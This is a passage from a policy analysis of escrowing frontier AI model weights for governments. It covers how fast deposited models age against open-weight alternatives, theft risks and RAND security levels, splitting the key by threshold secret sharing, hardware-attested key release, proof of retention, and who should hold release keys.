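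Cost changes even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need.

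The table applies these rates to a deposit of the best closed model, counting the model's age from its public release. It assumes that progress continues at the same pace and that the open-weight gap stays at 8 points.

| Age of the model | Points behind the newest closed model | Compared with the best open-weight model | Length of cyber task the newest model can do | Cost of the same quality from the newest models |
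| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 4.5 points ahead | 1.6 times as long | 53% |
| 6 months | 7 | 1 point ahead | 2.4 times as long | 28% |
| 12 months | 14 | 6 points behind | 5.9 times as long | 8% |

The actual scores show a similar pattern. Fable 5 scored 162 when it came out on 9 June 2026. The best model three months earlier was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 159. Six months earlier it was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153, and a year earlier it was o3, with 147. The best open-weight model on the day of Fable 5's release, Kimi K2.6, scored 151. A government holding a six-month-old deposit of Gemini 3 Pro would therefore have been slightly better off than one using Kimi K2.6, although Epoch's margins of error for the two overlap. OpenAI's o3 was the best model available when couriers took its weights to Los Alamos in May 2025, and about a year later anyone could download a better model.

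The government's own cost per answer should stay the same, or fall as its engineers improve the serving stack, so the last column of the table doesn't mean that its costs go up. But it would be using far more chips than work of that quality requires, and it could put them to better use by running a newer and smaller model. In an example from AISI, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got as far.

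### The best open-weight model as a fallback

A deposited model is worth escrowing only while it is better than the models the government could download for free. How long that lasts depends on how far free models lag behind frontier models, and estimates of that lag range from three to eight months.

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can handle. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months if an open model only has to score close enough for a plausible tie, and six months if it has to score higher.

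US government testers have found longer lags. They judged GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. The longest estimate puts DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber work, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, but on the networks it only matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusted the network result less because it had fewer networks than tasks. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI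 models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Only the first reason supports the case for escrow. A deposit would normally hold the version that customers use, so it wouldn't give the government a stronger model that the developer hadn't released.

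The delays in an ordinary escrow use up much of this lead. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks apart. If a cut-off came at a random moment in such a cycle, the newest model would be six weeks old on average. With 30 days allowed for each deposit, the newest version in escrow would be an average of 72 days old. An uncontested release under the Louisiana form takes another 35 days, so the model would be an average of 107 days old when the government received it.

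By Raschka's measure, a free model would already have overtaken the deposited model two weeks before. If the lag were eight months, the government would keep its advantage for about another four and a half months. A copy already running on the government's machines would avoid both delays and keep its lead two months longer.

Most of the leading free models are Chinese, and some ministries would refuse to run one even on their own machines. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, so a deposit would keep its value for those ministries almost twice as long as for governments that can use the best free model. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested. A government could put classifiers around such a model, but it would have to build them itself.

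In other ways the open-weight model is easier to use and keep current. The government can download it today, practise with it, and replace it when a better one comes out, even after the cut-off. Its engineers can also ask for help in public, which a confidential deposit might not allow.

### Why an older model may still be the better choice

Benchmark scores don't measure how well people know a model. Staff who have used one for a year know when to doubt it and have adjusted their prompts and forms to suit it. A hospital may have spent months checking it on its own cases. Switching to an unfamiliar model during a crisis would waste that work, even if the new model scored 7 points higher. AISI lists stability among the benefits of open-weight models, describing them as a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw. A released copy of a closed model would be just as stable, and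 the staff would already know it.

On many everyday tasks, an older model also does nearly as well as a newer one. GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated level with a model four months older than GPT-5.5, gives a rough idea of the gap. It scored 91 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96 for GPT-5.5. On a test of rewriting whole programs in another language, it scored 42, compared with 78. A ministry would hardly notice the difference when using its model to summarise reports, but would notice at once when using it to write software.

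Cyber defence is the clearest exception. A year-old model still finds flaws in the government's software as well as it did on the first day, but attackers will have moved on to newer models and found flaws that it misses. Mozilla's figures suggest that the free models attackers can use are improving faster than closed ones. The length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. For this work, a government should be ready to give up a familiar model within months.

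Facts also go out of date. A model's answers won't reflect a law or drug warning issued after its training unless the model can look it up. A ministry can deal with this by giving the model current documents, and staff will probably remember to do so if they know the model is old.

Approval and maintenance can also conflict. A hospital's approval usually covers a complete system, and every security patch changes that system slightly. If each patch required a new review, the hospital would have to choose between running an approved system with known flaws and running a patched one that nobody had approved. It should decide before any crisis which changes its engineers may make with only a test and no new review.

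## Keeping an escrowed copy from being stolen or misused

A government's plan for patches, staffing and an ageing model fails if someone else gets the deposit first. Until the deposit is released, someone has to guard a very valuable file, even though it may never be legitimately used.

### A second target

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. One is to find an extra copy with weaker protection than the main one, such as a forgotten backup, and an escrow deposit is an extra copy. If a thief had a 5 percent chance of stealing any given copy in a year, and the copies' defences were unrelated, adding a second copy would raise the yearly risk of theft from 5 percent to almost 10. With six copies, one held by the developer and one by each of five allied governments, the risk would be about 26 percent. The 5 percent is only an assumption, and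 developers already keep copies with cloud hosts, so one more would rarely double the risk.

A complete deposit would be more useful to a thief than the weights alone. It would include the model's architecture and working serving software, which a thief would otherwise have to find or reconstruct. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a developer's techniques, unlike its weights, are scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A deposit that included the training program and runbooks would gather many of those techniques in one place.

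Nobody can reverse the theft of model weights, because the developer can't disable the stolen file and the thief can copy it without limit. *AI Security Priorities* notes that fairly few fine-tuning examples can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. However, by RAND's count, a model that ranked among the best of its day has leaked for good at least once, and perhaps twice. Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024 had both already given copies of the leaked models to outsiders. These cases are closer to escrow than a break-in would be, because escrow also involves giving a copy to an outsider.

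Much of the advice on protecting weights therefore conflicts with escrow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends first reducing the number of people with access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a few physical locations so that outsiders can monitor every use.

The danger shrinks with time, because a stolen copy is worth much less once free models match it. An escrow agent should concentrate its protection on the newest deposit and destroy old ones that no beneficiary relies on.

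### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for model weights, based on interviews with security specialists, government staff and AI companies. Each level describes the kind of attacker a system should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and encryption |
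| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Dedicated machines, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, no way to recover a lost key, eight layers |

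In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a task force on SL5, estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) said no company met SL3.

By June 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly SL3 and found that Anthropic had adopted some SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. This is an outsider's judgement, and Anthropic removes security details from its public plans to avoid helping attackers. The article also says that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor. The group reportedly used the model rather than taking its weights, but an escrow agent would be another outside company with access.

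SL3 isn't meant to stop a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends SL4 for the industry, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI companies and government partners, drafts detailed requirements for the top level and acknowledges that some of them depart significantly from current practice. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

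### Whether an escrow agent could meet them

A commercial agent would have one advantage over a developer, because it can keep the weights switched off in a vault while a developer has to keep them connected to machines that serve millions of people. Anthropic (2026) doubted in May that isolated networks would be feasible for its own work within one or two years, but an agent that only stored files could use one much sooner.

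Cost is a bigger problem. Escode's ordinary service costs at most £1,850 a year. One round-the-clock guard post would cost £240,000 a year, assuming six guards at £40,000 each. A government could pay far more than the standard fee, but it would in effect be building a new institution. SL4 also calls for staff with experience dealing with intelligence agencies, and for vetting investors. Escode changed owners in 2026, and a government might want the power to veto such a sale.

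The agent would also have to open the vault often, because it would have to run each new model to verify it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that suggests how an agent could do this without seeing the weights. Britain's AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The enclave kept the weights hidden from the institute and the biology test questions hidden from Anthropic. Once everything was set up, the test took under two hours. The organisers had not yet done this with the largest models.

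A fast release also conflicts with strong security. The 10-gigabit connection that would let a ministry copy a model the size of Kimi K3 in 21 minutes would let a thief copy it just as quickly. If hardware limited the connection to one megabyte a second, copying the model would take either of them 18 days. The parties could avoid the delay by delivering an encrypted copy to the ministry in advance and putting only the key in escrow.

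The conflict is harder to avoid at SL5, because RAND's benchmark rules out any alternative way to reach the weights or retrieve a key, and the whole purpose of escrow is to provide one. RAND's experts were particularly worried about "break glass" access, meaning emergency powers to bypass security, because attackers can use it too. A commercial agent could plausibly reach SL3 with enough money, and perhaps SL4 for storage alone. An SL5 escrow would need government protection and an exception to RAND's rule.

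### Splitting the key

If the agent stores only encrypted weights, a thief also needs the key. The parties can divide the key among several holders using threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can recover the key, but any two together learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 6. The person dividing it picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and calculates 6 + 3x + 5x² for each holder, where x is the holder's number from 1 to 5. Each share is the remainder after dividing the result by 17.

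| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 + 3x + 5x² | 14 | 32 | 60 | 98 | 146 |
| Share | 14 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 10 |

The formula describes a curve, and three points are enough to determine it. The key is the curve's value where x is 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 find it by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results: 42 − 45 + 9 = 6. Holders 3, 4 and 5 multiply theirs by 10, −15 and 6 and get −45, which also becomes 6 after adding 17 three times. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part.

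Holders 1 and 2 have only two points between them. For each possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one curve fits both points and that key, so the two holders can't rule out any key. A real key is a much larger number, but each share still takes up only about 32 bytes.

The next table assumes that each holder is reachable on 90 percent of days, that a thief has a 5 percent chance a year of getting any one share, and that these chances are independent.

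| Arrangement | Chance of recovering the key on a given day | Chance that a thief gets the key in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One holder has the whole key | 90% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.12% |
| All five needed | 59% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five holders is therefore safer and more dependable than relying on one, as long as the holders are independent. If they all keep their shares with the same cloud company, or answer to the same minister, one break-in or one order could be enough to obtain the three shares needed. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines how China could trace AI agents to the people behind them, makes this point about state-appointed holders, whose independence it describes as "institutional, not mathematical".

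Splitting the key protects the weights only until the holders combine their shares. The machine that runs the model then has the whole key, and anyone who controls that machine may be able to copy the weights.

In theory, the parties could avoid putting the pieces together at all. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes splitting the model itself so that each party holds some of the weights, and cryptographic methods that let the parties run a model jointly. It found little earlier work on splitting models for this purpose. A ministry using such a scheme would need every required party to take part each time the model generated an answer, so one refusal could stop the service.

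### Releasing the key only to approved machines

A second design is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing, published an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. The standard is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

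In an escrow, the agent could act as the standard's custodian and operate the service that releases the key. It would work as follows:

1. The developer and the agent sign a policy that identifies the weights and lists the approved serving software. The list contains a "measurement" of each approved version, a kind of digital fingerprint.
2. The beneficiary's machine asks for the key, and the agent's service replies with a challenge that works only once.
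3. The machine's processor signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement of the software it is running and a temporary encryption key. Where the policy requires it, the AI chip supplies evidence too.
4. The service checks the signatures and the measurement. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can read it.

A thief who stole the encrypted files could not decrypt them on an unapproved machine. An approved machine must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

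The public demonstration proves much less than this. It is an ordinary program that uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, without secure hardware or a model. The software passes all 91 of the standard's tests, but these skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. That is more convincing evidence, but it is still far from a test with a frontier model running on dozens of chips.

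Even a perfect version would leave gaps. Pogorelec notes that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the hardware. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE warns that approving software doesn't remove any function it has for exporting the weights.

The lock could also keep out the rightful beneficiary. If a ministry planned to use Nvidia chips but could get only AMD chips in a crisis, or had to take over a national supercomputer without the required security features, the service would not release the key. An urgent security patch would also block release, because it changes the software's measurement. The parties could approve several kinds of chip in advance and let the standby operator sign patches, but each addition gives an attacker another way in. An emergency override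 would be another form of "break glass" access.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise expects such infrastructure to be difficult to build while models keep changing. Control of the keys is also a political problem. In current systems, it defaults to the hardware vendor, which is usually American, according to *AI Security Priorities*. A European government could have the weights and the machines and still depend on an American company to confirm that its chips were genuine.

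*AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger device, a sealed module that would both store the weights and run the model. Users could send it questions and receive answers but never reach the weights. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware resistant to tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from use. It would also have to be fast enough to serve a ministry and replaceable when a new model came out.

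Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). For an escrowed copy, this risk begins only when the beneficiary puts the model into service, because stored weights produce no answers to collect.

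### Proof that the developer still has the file

A proposal called proof of retention would avoid creating a second copy. The developer would keep the weights and periodically publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the original file.

The developer would first register a fingerprint of the file. An automated check would pick random blocks, and the developer would have to answer with a short value that it could calculate only from those blocks. If 1 percent of the blocks were missing or altered, a check of 460 blocks would have a 99 percent chance of detecting it. The developer could add spare data beforehand to repair smaller losses. Anyone could check the answers, which needn't reveal the weights.

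A developer could still register a file of zeros and store that instead of the model. An auditor would have to confirm that the registered file was the working model, perhaps in a secure enclave like the one in the British trial. The proof also doesn't cover the serving stack unless the developer registers that too.

The main weakness for a government that fears losing access is that the developer still has the only copy. The proof could help in a bankruptcy, because the government would know exactly which file to request from the trustee. But if the developer refused service, or the developer's own government forbade it, the government seeking access would have only proof that the model existed.

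### Misuse by the beneficiary

All of these protections are meant to stop thieves, but a government agency that is the beneficiary could also misuse a released model, for example to read its citizens' messages, select political opponents for investigation or break into other countries' networks. The developer could rely only on its contract, which a court can't enforce against use that nobody outside the agency knows about.

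A government might also claim that a release condition had occurred when it hadn't. A minister who wanted a model without its limits could provoke a cut-off by making demands the developer was bound to refuse. The government could also seize the deposit. RAND includes armed break-ins and military takeovers in its list of attacks and warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use the state's power at home.

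Escrow could add to this danger, even though a government that wants to spy on its citizens can already download an open-weight model and some agencies have frontier models on their own machines. Governments can't download the newest models, and the extra ability matters most in cyberattacks. It's also reasonable to object that a developer's executives are unelected, and that it isn't obvious they should decide what a democratic government may do. But a rule that lets elected bodies decide is worth having only if those bodies find out about the decision.

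### Who should hold the keys

The agency that needs the model could act fastest, and it knows best whether its service has failed. But it also has the strongest reason to exaggerate the emergency. Giving it the whole key would be almost the same as giving it the weights at the start.

A court is more independent, and judges already decide urgent requests for search warrants at night. But a judge hears only the evidence presented, which in a secret case often comes from the agency alone. Courts can also be reluctant to overrule the executive on security, especially in wartime.

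A legislature has the best claim to decide how the state uses such a powerful tool, and it could attach conditions to a release. But it may be in recess or dissolved for an election when a crisis comes. A small committee could act sooner, though its majority may support the government it is supposed to check.

Involving allied states would make it harder for one government to misuse the model in secret, but it would also give foreign governments a say in a national emergency. An ally might refuse consent because it disagreed with the policy or because the developer's government had threatened it.

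A private agent has no obvious stake in how the government uses the model and can follow a written procedure. But under ordinary escrow contracts, the agent avoids disputed decisions and accepts very little liability. The state where it does business could also force it to act.

Each of these holders has a serious weakness, so a three-of-five scheme with one share for each is more attractive than relying on any single holder. Only one of the ten possible groups of three (the agency, the ally and the private agent) leaves out both the court and the legislature. A country could close this gap by requiring the court's share in every release, but the court could then block any release by itself.

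The same scheme could help protect against government cut-offs. In a three-of-five scheme, releasing the key takes three holders, and so does blocking its release. If two of the holders for a European deposit were American, the US government could not use them to open the deposit or keep it closed. But it would have to approve this arrangement before the weights left the country, which would mean giving up some of its power to impose a cut-off.

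Key holders could also keep some control after the release. Under a system like the Weight Custody Manifest, three of the five key holders might have to renew the government's permission every week, after an inspector examined how it was using the model. They could then stop abuse, but they could also cut off a hospital in the middle of a crisis. The arrangement would work better against a single agency acting in secret than against a whole government, which would own the machines and might have the experts to extract the key from them.
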